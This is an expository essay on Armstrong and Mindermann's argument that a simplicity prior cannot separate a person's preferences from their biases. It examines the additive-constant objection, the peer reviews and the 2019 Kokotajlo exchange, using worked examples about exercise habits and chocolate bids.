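# The additive-constant objection to Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that simplicity cannot reveal preferences

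## The 2017 argument that simplicity cannot reveal what a person wants

Inverse reinforcement learning methods use machine learning to infer a person's goals from their behaviour. People make mistakes, so an action may reflect either what a person wants or an error. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued that choosing the simplest explanation of the behaviour would not separate the two, because absurd explanations are at least as simple as the sensible one. The NeurIPS conference published their paper in 2018. Critics objected that their measure of simplicity, the length of the shortest computer program, is defined only up to an additive constant, a fixed number of bits that depends on the programming language. That constant may be large enough to hide a difference in simplicity that favours the sensible explanation.

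The argument began as *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* (2017), a post on the forum LessWrong by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It was posted on 13 October 2017, according to GreaterWrong (2017), a mirror of the site. The post already contains most of what the later dispute concerns.

### Wants, behaviour and the planner between them

Suppose Nora intends to exercise but watches a lot of television. She faces only two situations, a weekday evening after work and a Saturday morning, and in each she either exercises or watches television. An agent's policy, written π, specifies what the agent would do in every situation. Nora's policy is to watch television on weekday evenings and exercise on Saturday mornings.

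A reward function, R, scores each action in each situation and stands for what the person wants. People often fail to do what would serve them best, so Armstrong and Mindermann connect R with the person's policy, π, through a planner, p. The planner maps reward functions to policies and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A planner and a reward function form a compatible pair, or a decomposition of the policy, when together they yield the observed behaviour, that is, when p(R) = π.

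The reason to split up the policy is to learn R, which can be more useful than π. A machine that only copied π would reproduce Nora's evenings on the sofa, while one that knew R could do better than she does, for instance by finding her a class at lunchtime, before she is tired. A reward function can also still apply in new surroundings, where a record of old habits may be useless, and it is usually a much shorter description of a task than the policy.

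All of this depends on inferring R correctly. Standard methods assume that people act optimally, or optimally apart from random noise. Nora consistently watches television, five evenings out of five, so a method that allows only for random errors will lead us to conclude that she likes television.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows π perfectly, including what Nora would do in situations that never arise, so further watching could not help. In the post, Armstrong also lets the observer see how her brain is wired, but he sets aside what the wiring might add because using it would take extra assumptions. He illustrates the point with an artificial agent, H, that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, then keeps pressing a second button until the outsider presses the switch again. Even with nothing about H hidden, an observer can still say that H wants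 the first button pressed and the switch overrides that preference, as coercive brain surgery might, or that H wants the second pressed and the switch frees it from a constraint, or that the switch changes what H enjoys.

Some readers thought H was not the kind of thing that has preferences. One of them, commenting under a second copy of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, asked about the preferences of a retractable pen. Armstrong replied that the many human values that people haven't examined much behave rather like H and its buttons.

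### Five explanations of one routine

Most people who know Nora would say that she wants to exercise and that tiredness gets in the way. The intended pair is the compatible pair that matches human judgement about what a person wants and where they err. For Nora, its reward function gives exercise 1 and television 0 in both situations. Its planner picks the option with the higher score on Saturday, but on a weekday evening it picks television whatever the scores are.

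Armstrong and Mindermann build three more pairs mechanically from π. These degenerate pairs contain no useful information about what Nora wants.

- The indifferent planner, p_π, turns every reward function into π. Pair it with a reward of zero for everything, and Nora wants nothing and simply runs through her routine.
- The greedy planner, p_g, takes whichever action scores highest at that moment. Pair it with R_π, a reward function that gives 1 to the action π prescribes and 0 to any other, and Nora is perfectly rational and wants exactly what she does.
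- The anti-greedy planner, −p_g, takes whichever action scores lowest. Pair it with −R_π, and Nora dislikes everything she does and unfailingly picks the worst option.

A fifth pair comes from the intended pair. For any planner p, −p is the planner that flips the sign of the reward function before planning, so −p(R) = p(−R). The negated pair is (−p, −R). On this reading, Nora wants to avoid exercise. She avoids it on weekdays only because she is too tired to choose, and on Saturdays she reliably acts against what she wants.

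| Pair | Scores on a weekday evening (television, exercise) | Scores on Saturday (television, exercise) | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended (p, R) | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | Television on weekday evenings regardless; highest score on Saturday |
| Indifferent (p_π, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Follows π regardless |
| Greedy (p_g, R_π) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Highest score |
| Anti-greedy (−p_g, −R_π) | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Lowest score |
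| Negated (−p, −R) | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | Television on weekday evenings regardless; lowest score on Saturday |

Each row gives television on weekday evenings and exercise on Saturday. The check works for the negated pair with any person and any policy: −p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

Every row gives the same behaviour for Nora, but the rows imply very different ways to help her. A machine that adopted the first pair would try to get her to the gym. One that adopted the greedy pair would leave her evenings as they are, and one that adopted the negated pair would try to keep her from exercising at all. The greedy pair is close to what economists call revealed preference, which infers what people want from their choices by assuming they choose rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this as a fair approximation in many cases, but someone who misses a goal they could have reached did not necessarily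 want to miss it.

### Any want fits any behaviour

These five are only a sample. Suppose that R rewards Nora only for collecting stamps. The indifferent planner turns every reward function, including this one, into her usual routine, so the pair is compatible. The same construction works for any reward function and any policy, so every reward function fits every policy. Similarly, any planner that can produce π does so for some reward function. An observer therefore can't learn anything about what Nora wants from her behavior without assuming something about her rationality.

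Armstrong and Mindermann call this a no-free-lunch result, after a group of theorems showing that no method of learning or optimisation does better than another without some assumption about the problem. They also use regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best one for a given reward function, to measure how badly a machine could do if it doesn't know the reward function. Whatever policy the machine follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could incur under any reward function.

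A commenter on the 2018 repost of Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* suggested simply ruling out the obviously wrong reward functions. The commenter had used a kitchen knife that morning to make a sandwich rather than stab anyone, and took this as reason enough to discard any reward function on which stabbing was the aim. Armstrong agreed that rejecting a particular reward function is easy. But an enormous number of others remain, and he thought that supplying enough such judgements to single out the right one would amount to writing it by hand.

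The commenter's rule is an example of what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, an assumption about planners or rewards that nobody can learn from behaviour and that favours some compatible pairs over others. They think people must already share such assumptions, because people judge what others want all the time and often agree. The open question in 2017 was whether a general preference for simplicity could replace such assumptions, so that nobody would need to assume anything about human beings in particular.

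### Why simplicity looked like the remedy

There was good reason to expect that simplicity could reveal what a person wants. Infinitely many rules fit any finite set of observations, but learning from data still works because learners favour simple rules and the world is simple enough for such rules to work well. Favouring simple rules is the usual way around a no-free-lunch result. It seemed promising for Nora too, because "She wants to exercise but gives in when she is tired" is a shorter explanation than a list of everything she would ever do. Armstrong says in the post that he at first thought simplicity might help.

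The 2017 argument uses Kolmogorov complexity to measure simplicity. The complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. For a planner and a reward function, x is a complete description of the pair. No algorithm can compute K for every object, so both sides have to argue from bounds instead of measuring the pairs and comparing them.

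Program length depends on the language in which one writes the program, here called the reference language. The invariance theorem limits how much. For any two languages L and M there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

|K_L(x) − K_M(x)| ≤ c.

An interpreter for M written in L is an L program that can run any M program. Putting it in front of the shortest M program for x gives an L program for x, so K_L(x) exceeds K_M(x) by at most the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x. The same reasoning works with the languages exchanged. This is the additive constant in its original form, and a similar constant arises whenever a fixed operation turns one object into another.

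The constant c need not be small. One could contrive a language in which the single symbol 0 encodes Nora's intended pair and every other pair needs an extremely long program. Armstrong and Mindermann raise this case and grant that their thesis is false in such a language. They restrict the thesis to "reasonable" languages and acknowledge that defining "reasonable" is a long-standing open problem.

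A simplicity prior converts these lengths into probabilities. It gives an object of complexity K a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, so each bit saved doubles the weight. An explanation 10 bits shorter than its rival starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 in its favor. At 20 bits the odds exceed a million to 1, and at 100 bits they are about 10³⁰ to 1.

People usually ignore a constant of this sort because it does little lasting harm in most uses of such a prior. A theory that starts with an unfair advantage makes worse predictions than the truth does, so enough data will remove the advantage. The constant matters much more here because compatible pairs all yield exactly the same policy, so nothing Nora does can change the odds the prior sets between them.

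Rohin Shah, who introduced the 2018 repost, compared the prior to regularisation, the machine-learning practice of penalising complicated models. He noted that Armstrong's proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to every such penalty, but he took it as a sign that other penalties would fail too.

### The theorem and its proof

Let (p, R) be the intended pair. Armstrong's theorem in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* is that each of the other four pairs is either simpler than (p, R) or differs from it in Kolmogorov complexity by a constant that is independent of (p, R). (The post has a "fully rational" planner in place of the greedy one. With a reward for following π, the two choose alike.)

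The proof consists of short conversion programs. Start with the shortest program that outputs the intended pair. Add a routine that applies p to R, and the output is π. The routine is the same for Nora as for anyone else, because it only has to feed one object into another. Call its length a. Then add a second fixed routine, of length b, that wraps π in a planner which ignores its input and attaches a reward of zero. The output is now the indifferent pair. In symbols,

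K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a

K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(π) + b

and therefore

K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + a + b.

For the greedy pair, the second routine instead builds a reward function that returns 1 when an action agrees with π and 0 otherwise, and adds an instruction to pick the action with the highest score. The anti-greedy pair is the greedy pair with two minus signs added, and the negated pair is the intended pair with two minus signs added.

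The degenerate pairs cannot be much more complex than the intended pair, but they may be far simpler. They surely are for Nora as described here, since her whole policy has two entries and no theory of tiredness could be shorter than a list of them. A real person's policy covers an enormous number of situations, so it is at least conceivable that the shortest way to produce it includes a description of what the person wants.

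The theorem still allows the simplicity prior to strongly favour the intended pair. Suppose the intended pair for a real person takes a million bits and the conversion routines take 100. The theorem then guarantees an indifferent pair of at most 1,000,100 bits. If no shorter program for the indifferent pair exists, the prior favours the intended pair by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, even though the indifferent pair is longer by only one part in ten thousand.

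### Two claims that need separate support

The case against simplicity thus rests on two claims:

1. The degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity among all compatible pairs.
2. The intended pair is well above that minimum.

The conversion argument supports claim 1. Its first step works for any compatible pair, including the simplest, so the degenerate pairs are at most a + b bits more complex than the simplest pair. The size of a + b depends on the reference language.

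Claim 2 does not follow from the theorem. Armstrong argued for it in a follow-up post in early November 2017, reasoning that the intended pair has to contain information about a person's biases that the degenerate pairs can omit. His *Reward learning summary* (2017), from the end of that month, distinguishes the point that a simplicity prior does not remove the no-free-lunch result from the worse problem that such a prior can push an observer away from any reasonable pair. The paper proves Claim 1 as a proposition, for languages that meet a stated condition, but presents Claim 2 as a conjecture, supported by arguments that Armstrong and Mindermann describe as mostly qualitative.

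The additive-constant objection is strongest if claim 1 holds without claim 2. The intended pair could then be the simplest by as much as a + b bits, and even a modest lead in bits would make it overwhelmingly more probable than the others. If claim 2 is also true, and the intended pair is thousands of bits longer than the degenerate pairs, a constant of a few hundred bits is too small to make up the difference.

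Neither claim covers the negated pair. Negating a pair twice restores the original, so the complexities of (p, R) and (−p, −R) differ by at most the number of bits needed to encode the two minus signs, and either pair could be the simpler one. Even someone who refuted claim 2 and showed that the intended pair is simpler than every degenerate one would still have to rely on that difference to tell what Nora wants from its exact opposite.

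## The size of the constant, from the first drafts to the published paper

Armstrong and Mindermann tried to prove that the intended pair is well above the minimum complexity before they settled for conjecturing it. Versions 2 and 3 of their draft contain a theorem that every degenerate pair is strictly simpler than the intended one, provided that a person's biases take enough bits to describe. The number of bits required is a multiple of a constant, C, and the drafts put no upper limit on C.

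### The theorem in the drafts

The theorem relies on the bias function, B, which measures how far the policy falls short of the best action in each situation, according to a given pair. Under Nora's intended pair, B is 1 on a weekday evening, when she watches television although exercise would have scored higher, and 0 on a Saturday. It is 0 everywhere under the indifferent and greedy pairs, and 1 everywhere under the anti-greedy pair. B takes only a few symbols to write down for any of those three pairs, but for a real person's intended pair it would vary from situation to situation.

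Let C be enough bits to encode any one of the fixed routines in the proof. The argument has two steps and one assumption.

The first step builds the degenerate pairs. Take the shortest program for π and wrap its output in the routines that turn a policy into a degenerate pair. The wrapping costs at most 4C bits, so

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + 4C.

The second step extracts information from the intended pair. Take the shortest program for (p, R) and apply p to R, which gives π. Then compare each action in π with the best action under R, which gives B. This costs at most C bits, so

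K(π, B) ≤ K(p, R) + C.

The assumption is that the policy and the bias function together cost a good deal more than the policy alone:

K(π, B) > K(π) + 5C.

Putting the three together,

K(p, R) ≥ K(π, B) − C > K(π) + 4C ≥ K(degenerate pair).

The 5C is the sum of 4C for building and C for extracting. The assumption fails if some short program can compute the bias function B from the policy π, because B would then add almost nothing to the complexity of π.

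Suppose C is 200 bits, or 25 characters of ordinary program text. The routines would be roughly that long in Python, where `max(A,key=lambda a:R(s,a))`, which picks the highest-scoring action, takes 26 characters. The degenerate pairs then have a complexity of at most K(π) + 800 bits.

If the bias function adds 600 bits to the policy, the second step shows only that the intended pair has complexity at least K(π) + 400. That is below the upper bound for the degenerate pairs, so the theorem doesn't establish which is simpler. These bounds allow the intended pair to be 400 bits simpler than a degenerate one, or thousands of bits more complex. If the bias function adds 2,000 bits, the intended pair has complexity at least K(π) + 1,800, and each degenerate pair is simpler by at least 1,000 bits. The bounds guarantee that the degenerate pairs are simpler once the bias function adds more than 5C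 bits, which is 1,000 bits here.

### The objection in peer review

NeurIPS 2018 published the paper's reviews. Reviewer 2 puzzled over the function B until it dropped out in the last line of the proof, and then praised the result. Reviewer 3 objected to the constant.

Reviewer 3 called the 5C gap a strong assumption that the paper did not justify, and thought that its coefficient looked contrived to make the proof work. The larger C is, the more the theorem assumes. C might well be large, the reviewer pointed out, because a single number has to satisfy all the inequalities at once. (It also makes the bound cruder than it need be, since the proof charges every step at the price of the dearest one.)

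Reviewer 3 had a similar complaint about a ranking result in the submission, which placed the degenerate pairs among roughly the 2^(K(π) + 4C) simplest pairs in the language. This result would be more impressive if the list were short, but its length grows exponentially with C. The constant alone multiplies the length by about 10²⁴ if C is 20 bits, and by about 10²⁴¹ if C is 200 bits. The reviewer asked for upper bounds on C to make both results meaningful.

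The reviewer was asking for rigour more than rejecting the paper, expected the central claim to survive, and thought the informal argument for it made sense. After reading Armstrong and Mindermann's reply, Reviewer 3 found their explanation of why the bias function is complex even given the policy convincing, and raised the paper's score. The update does not mention the size of C again. It may not have needed to, because if the bias function adds 50,000 bits, a C of 200 or even 2,000 would not change the conclusion. But the theorem then depends on how C compares with the complexity the bias function adds, and nobody had measured either.

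### What the published paper proves

The final version dropped 4C and 5C. Armstrong and Mindermann instead define what they require of a reference language, using four conversions. Three of them take any compatible pair, compute its policy and build one of the degenerate pairs from it. The fourth negates both the planner and the reward function. The F-complexity of a language is the most that any of these conversions can add to the complexity of any pair, and a language is c-reasonable if its F-complexity is at most c bits. Two pairs are of "comparable complexity" if their complexities differ by at most the same c.

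With these definitions the proofs are short. Proposition 7 states that, in a c-reasonable language, the three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest compatible pair. This follows from applying the 2017 conversion argument to that pair. Proposition 8 states that the intended and negated pairs are of comparable complexity, since the fourth conversion turns each into the other.

Reviewer 3 had asked how large the constant could be. The published paper describes a reasonable language as one whose constant, c, "we feel is intuitively low enough". Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons to expect a low c. Picking the best action, for example, needs only a loop, a reference to R, a comparison and perhaps the storage of a new value. But they give no figure, and without one the definition excludes very little. Every language to which the invariance theorem applies is c-reasonable for some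 c, because each conversion has a program of finite length. Even the contrived language in which the symbol 0 stands for the intended pair, and in which the theorem is false, is c-reasonable if c is enormous.

The drafts derived a claim from the 5C assumption, and that claim became Conjecture 9 in the published paper. The conjecture is that, for a human policy and a reasonable language, the complexity of a reasonable compatible pair is not close to the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann explain that they could not easily formalise "reasonable", because anyone with a formal definition would probably have solved the original problem. They support the conjecture with qualitative arguments, which their critics addressed in 2019.

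With this change, Armstrong and Mindermann are more candid about what they have proved, but they did not make it throughout the paper. In the informal Theorem 2, they still claim that there are degenerate pairs of *lower* complexity than the intended one, although Proposition 7 shows only that the complexity of these pairs is not much higher.

### From bits to odds

In a c-reasonable language, the intended pair can be at most c bits simpler than a degenerate pair. This follows from the definitions, although neither the paper nor the reviews derive it. There is no limit on how much more complex the intended pair can be, because no proposition gives an upper bound on K(p, R).

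As in the earlier example of a million-bit pair, a difference in length that is tiny relative to the total lengths can still make a large difference in probability. If c is 20, the intended pair may be about a million times more probable than any one of the degenerate pairs, and if c is 200, it could be 10⁶⁰ times more probable. Being close to minimal guarantees that a degenerate pair is about as probable as the intended pair only if c is a few bits. To guarantee that it is at least a tenth as probable, c would have to be no more than 3.3 bits, which is less than half a character of Python.

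So Proposition 7 alone is compatible with a simplicity prior that works very well. Adding Conjecture 9 changes the result. If the intended pair is more than c bits above the minimum and the degenerate pairs are at most c bits above it, the degenerate pairs are simpler, but they might be simpler by only one bit, which gives odds of 2 to 1. For the prior to strongly favor the degenerate pairs, the intended pair must be well over c bits above the minimum.

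### What a change of language can undo

A gap measured in one language may shrink or reverse in another. Suppose that the intended pair is g bits longer than a degenerate pair in language L. Let u be the length of an interpreter for L written in M, and v the length of an interpreter for M written in L. Moving to M can lengthen the degenerate pair by at most u bits and shorten the intended pair by at most v, so the gap in M is at least

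g − (u + v).

By the same reasoning, it is at most g + (u + v). The gap is sure to keep its direction only if g is larger than u + v. If each interpreter is 300 bits long, a gap of 1,000 bits stays at 400 or more, which is still overwhelming. A gap of 500 bits could become a 100-bit lead for the intended pair, with odds of about 10³⁰ to 1 in its favour.

Andrei Kolmogorov, after whom the measure is named, guessed in 1965 that "reasonable" choices of machine would give estimates differing by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. The complexity of the text of *War and Peace* would then be practically the same under any of them. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes this guess. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) notes that the constant between Lisp and Python may be large but becomes irrelevant for long enough strings. For short strings, the choice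 of machine can dominate the measurement, a difficulty that *LT^2C^2* (2013) treats as fundamental.

The constant has to be small relative to the difference between the two complexities the prior compares, not just relative to the complexity of a human policy, which is surely large. A few hundred bits hardly matter to the length of *War and Peace*, but they matter a great deal to which of two editions is longer if the editions differ by only a few hundred bits. On Kolmogorov's estimate, a gap of tens of thousands of bits between the intended and degenerate pairs would hold in any reasonable language, but a gap of a few hundred might not.

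### The negated pair

The same arithmetic gives a different result for (−p, −R), the pair that reverses everything Nora wants. Proposition 8 limits the gap between this pair and the intended pair (p, R) to c bits in both directions, so neither can be simpler by thousands of bits, however complex human biases are, but either could be simpler by a few. Suppose the shortest program for the negated pair is the shortest program for the intended one with two minus signs added, at 8 bits each. The intended pair is then 16 bits simpler, so a simplicity prior in that language would favor what Nora wants over its opposite by 65,536 to 1, although Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from Proposition 8 that complexity cannot distinguish the two.

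But a small change of language reverses the lead. Suppose a language M runs every program of L and flips both signs whenever the output is a pair. In M, the intended pair has the length that the negated pair has in L, and vice versa, so a lead of 16 bits becomes a deficit of 16 bits. M is a reasonable language, since it in effect records costs where L records rewards, and engineers often describe a task by its costs. Someone who relies on simplicity to get the sign right has to explain first why programs should be written in L rather than M.

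### Who chooses the language?

Defenders of the 2017 argument can reply that a language favouring the intended pair has the answer built into it. In the comments on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong made much the same point about adding hand-picked judgements until only the right reward function remained.

The contrived language shows what "built in" means. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to make such a language by changing an ordinary one only so that one very short program triggers a long one. In Nora's case, the program 0 could print her intended pair, and 1 followed by any ordinary program could run that program. Her intended pair would then take one bit, and every other pair would take one bit more than before. But an interpreter for this language, written in the ordinary one, would have to contain a complete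 description of the intended pair, so the million bits would have moved from the program into the language.

The bound on gaps makes the reply more precise. If the intended pair is 10,000 bits longer than a degenerate one in L, it can be shorter in M only if u + v exceeds 10,000. The two languages would then be much further apart than Kolmogorov thought reasonable languages would be, and one could fairly suspect that somebody designed M to favor the intended pair. If the gap in L is 300 bits, an ordinary language could reverse it without being designed to. A critic who thinks the intended pair is already the simplest in ordinary languages doesn't need a special one. The reply is therefore only as strong as the case for a large gap, which is Conjecture 9.

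The dispute would be easier to settle if there were one natural language in which to count. Armstrong and Mindermann give two references for this open problem. One is a paper on test environments for AI safety, apparently cited by mistake in place of *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), which does discuss the problem. Admitting only languages that have a short interpreter on some reference machine, or requiring short interpreters in both directions, just moves the choice to the reference machine, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) suggests arguing about encodings instead. Choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing a scheme for encoding the others, and people may find it easier to agree on a natural encoding than on a natural machine. This would not obviously help with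 Nora, because an encoding that starts from tables of behaviour suits the degenerate pairs, one that starts from goals and obstacles suits the intended pair, and both look natural enough.

Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, doubts that there is any principled way to single out a most natural machine. Each universal machine yields a predictor of bit sequences that favours those with short programs. Sterkenburg draws on a theorem of Wood, Sunehag and Hutter that these predictors are exactly the ones a Bayesian gets by choosing prior weights over all the hypotheses that a machine can approximate, as long as a machine can approximate the weights too. Choosing a machine is therefore equivalent to choosing a prior. Ray Solomonoff, who founded this approach to prediction, long regarded the dependence on a machine as a serious flaw and looked for an objective way to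 choose one. Sterkenburg reports that Solomonoff later accepted the choice as an essentially subjective piece of prior information. Markus Müller, who tried in 2010 to construct a version that did not depend on the machine, concluded that "There is no way to get completely rid of machine-dependence".

This is tolerable for prediction, since changing the machine changes the total number of errors by at most a constant when the sequence is computable and deterministic. It is less tolerable for an agent that acts on its prior, such as AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs possible environments by simplicity and picks the actions with the best expected results. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows that no invariance theorem holds for AIXI. It may never explore enough to correct a bad prior, and some choices of machine make it behave drastically worse. *Embedded Universal Predictive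 Intelligence* (2025) describes the same weakness and notes that a good method of exploration can reduce it. That remedy is unavailable in Nora's case because the observer has nothing left to explore.

People might still share a language that suits the task. The post *Human priors, features and models, languages, and Solmonoff induction* compares a person's stock of concepts to a programming language, in which familiar situations have short descriptions and strange ones need long descriptions full of caveats. A music fan and a prisoner would find different things simple, but both have concepts for dealing with other people. In a language made of those concepts, "she wants to exercise but she is tired" might be very short. A critic could argue that simplicity does reveal preferences when it is measured in the right language. For Armstrong and Mindermann, choosing that language would itself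 be a normative assumption.

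## The 2019 exchange over whether the intended pair could be the simplest

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI risk, posted a reply to Armstrong and Mindermann. He accepted claim 1, that the degenerate pairs have close to the minimum complexity. But he argued that the paper gives very little reason to believe claim 2, that the intended pair is well above that minimum. Armstrong answered in the comments, and Rohin Shah and Issa Rice joined in.

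Every degenerate pair contains the policy, so a program that outputs one has to produce π. Suppose the shortest way to generate everything Nora would do is to start from what she wants, R, and apply her planning habits, p, including the effects of tiredness. The shortest program for the indifferent pair would then contain p and R, compute p(R), and wrap the result in a planner that ignores its input. That program would be slightly longer than one that only outputs p and R.

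Kokotajlo uses the term "Occam sufficiency hypothesis" for the idea that the intended pair is the simplest way to generate the policy. The proof of claim 1 is compatible with this hypothesis, because Proposition 7 puts the degenerate pairs within c bits of the simplest pair, which may be the intended one.

He doesn't believe the hypothesis, only that the paper fails to refute it. One of his doubts is that the shortest program for a person's policy might be bizarre. It could simulate a universe with simple laws until intelligent beings there write out the policy in flaming letters, and then read them. He also expects better theories of the brain to explain behaviour with many components that don't divide neatly into a planner and a reward function. People would then have to argue about which components a machine should respect and which it should try to improve on.

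### The paper's three arguments

Armstrong and Mindermann first argue that human irrationality is complicated. They cite an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of irrelevant numbers to influence judgements, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. To specify a pair, one has to know how strong anchoring is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judging other people may be complicated even though it feels easy, since social skills also feel easy and are very hard to program.

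Kokotajlo agrees that the intended pair is complicated, but argues that everything else that generates the policy is complicated too, because the policy comes from a huge, messy neural network in a varied environment. The indifferent pair has to reproduce the same inflated bids for chocolate and leaves out only the judgement that they are mistakes.

The paper next argues that even someone who knew π completely would have to make many choices that π doesn't settle in order to reach that judgement. American and Indian subjects gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People disagree about which answers are rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side. The order of questions also affects how people describe their own values. A pair would therefore contain information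 about the culture, personality and recent history of the person judging.

Kokotajlo replies that a pair can contain more information than the policy without being more complex. There are many ways to generate any policy, so specifying one always adds information, even if it is the shortest, whose length is by definition the policy's complexity. He compares a long row of nines with a phrase that gives the number of digits. The phrase is shorter, even though it also contains information about how to spell "digits".

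That answers the inference, but the disagreement remains. If two cultures would settle on different pairs for Nora, at most one of those pairs can be the simplest, and someone has to explain why that one counts as intended. How much this matters depends on the number of choices. If a short program could list 1,000 reasonable pairs, picking one would take about 10 bits. If judges had to make thousands of separate choices that no general rule settled, specifying those choices would take thousands of bits.

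The last argument is that people have looked for a simple route from behaviour to preferences for thousands of years without finding one. Kokotajlo points out that physicists haven't found a complete set of laws either, and that they don't work by listing every possible theory in order of length and checking each against the data. Yet many people think this procedure would find the true laws, given enough data and computing power.

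Kokotajlo also describes a case where people seem to use simplicity to judge what someone wants. A person professes concern for the poor but gives little, conspicuously, and to ineffective causes. This person may want to help and have a separate excuse for each lapse, or may want other people to think that he cares. The second explanation is much simpler, and Kokotajlo is inclined to count that as evidence for it. But the same reasoning could mislead us about Nora, because "she likes television" is simpler than "she wants to exercise but gives in when she is tired", at least until we consider everything else she does.

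### The argument from the bias function

In his main reply, Armstrong returns to the reasoning behind the abandoned theorem in the drafts. The intended pair yields both the policy and a complicated bias function, B, so it must be at least as complex as the two together, up to a constant. Either there is a simple way to derive B from the policy, or the intended pair is considerably more complex than the policy. Armstrong grants that a simple derivation is possible, but nobody has found one, and he takes this as evidence that none exists.

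He compares two zipped files, each compressed as much as possible. The first unzips to a picture, perhaps with a small blank picture alongside. The second unzips to the same picture and a large, detailed one. Unless the detailed picture can be worked out from the shared one, the second file has to be bigger. The shared picture stands for the policy and the detailed one for the bias function.

Kokotajlo objected that a pair doesn't unzip to anything. One can apply p to R, or compare the result with the best action, or do any number of other things, and the pair itself doesn't specify which. Armstrong explained that by the zipped version he meant the shortest algorithm that outputs the object in question. His argument then comes down to two inequalities:

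K(p, R) > K(π, B) > K(π).

Kokotajlo rejected the first of these as begging the question. If his hypothesis is true, K(p, R) is about the same as K(π), and there can be no large gap anywhere in the chain. The charge is fair, but it applies to the second inequality. The first inequality holds to within a constant whether or not the hypothesis is true, because a fixed routine computes π and B from the pair. The gap has to come from the second. If the shortest program for π contains p and R, a few more lines will make it output B as well, and all three complexities are equal to within a constant.

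Armstrong's last answer, which ends the exchange between the two, in effect accepts this. He writes that there might be a simple way to construct the bias function from the policy, but that someone needs to support that claim, and that the failure to find a construction counts against it.

In a footnote to one of his comments, Armstrong compares A, the simplest algorithm for the policy, with A′, the simplest for the policy and the bias function together. If n algorithms no longer than A′ generate the policy, someone who has the policy can identify A′ by its place in the list of those algorithms, which takes log₂(n) bits. That is 3 bits if n is 8, and 10,000 bits if n is 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Armstrong concludes that little extra information is needed if A′ is close in complexity to A, as Kokotajlo's hypothesis predicts. Knowing n would settle the matter, but the footnote gives no way to estimate it.

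The failure to find a simple derivation is weaker evidence than Armstrong suggests, because "simple" here means short, and a short program can be impossible to run in practice. For example, a program could take the policy π and the length of its shortest program, run all programs of that length in parallel until one outputs π, and then split that program into p and R to compute B. It would be short, even counting the roughly 20 bits needed to state a length of around a million bits. If the Occam sufficiency hypothesis is true, and p and R are easy to pick out, this program derives B from π, but nobody could have run it on a human's policy.

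Picking out p and R may not be easy, though, as Kokotajlo's own doubt about the brain suggests. If the shortest program for Nora's policy has 100 components, marking each as part of what she wants or part of how she plans could take 100 bits. Building a degenerate pair from the same program might take about as many, and then the additive constant would decide which pair was simpler. With 10,000 components and no shortcut for marking them, the marking would take far more bits than building the degenerate pair, so the constant would not decide.

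### Six explanations of a chocolate bid

Armstrong later restated his case in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, arguing that human biases and preferences together contain more information than the full human policy, so the extra information has to come from normative assumptions. He hopes few are needed. A machine that already understood human concepts might only have to be told to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true.

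A commenter doubted the premise because behaviour contains much information unrelated to beliefs or preferences. The reply was that "humans are always fully rational" explains all behaviour and is strictly simpler than any explanation that includes biases. This reply assumes claim 2 again. If Nora is fully rational, her reward function must account for everything she does, and the shortest way to write that function may include a description of her biases.

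In a follow-up, *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, Armstrong describes a person bidding for chocolate at an auction whose rules reward honest bids. She values milk chocolate at €40 and dark chocolate at €30. Before each sale, the announcer describes the milk chocolate as "sweet" or the dark chocolate as "sour", and mentions either 60, which raises her bid by €10, or 0, which lowers it by €10. She therefore bids €50 or €30 for milk chocolate and €40 or €20 for dark. Six pairs produce these bids.

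| What she wants | Her biases |
|---|---|
| Milk chocolate | Anchoring |
| Milk chocolate, and to name prices near the number she heard | None |
| Dark chocolate | Anchoring, and being swayed by "sweet" and "sour" |
| Dark chocolate, and to name prices near the number she heard | Being swayed by "sweet" and "sour" |
| Dark chocolate, and chocolate with a pleasant description | Anchoring |
| Dark chocolate, chocolate with a pleasant description, and to name prices near the number she heard | None |

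Picking the right row takes log₂(6), or about 2.6 bits. The example shows that the bids don't determine what she wants, but any plausible additive constant would be much larger than 2.6 bits. A thousand independent ambiguities of this kind would add about 2,600 bits, but far fewer if one general rule, such as "anchoring is always a bias", settled most of them.

An experiment that lets the bidder choose the number the announcer mentions might help. Someone who enjoys matching the number should choose 0 and pay less, whereas someone who knows she is prone to anchoring might choose her true valuation. A fully rational explanation of the second choice needs a further, rather contrived desire. Armstrong replies that this desire looks contrived only because we take so much about people for granted, including that they want money and are fairly competent at getting it. Similarly, a program for the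 god Thor would be vastly longer than one for Maxwell's equations, even though Thor feels like a simpler explanation of lightning. He thinks the fully rational explanation "might well be" the simpler one without the assumptions about people. As in the original dispute, nobody has measured how simple either explanation is.

### Would the same argument discredit physics?

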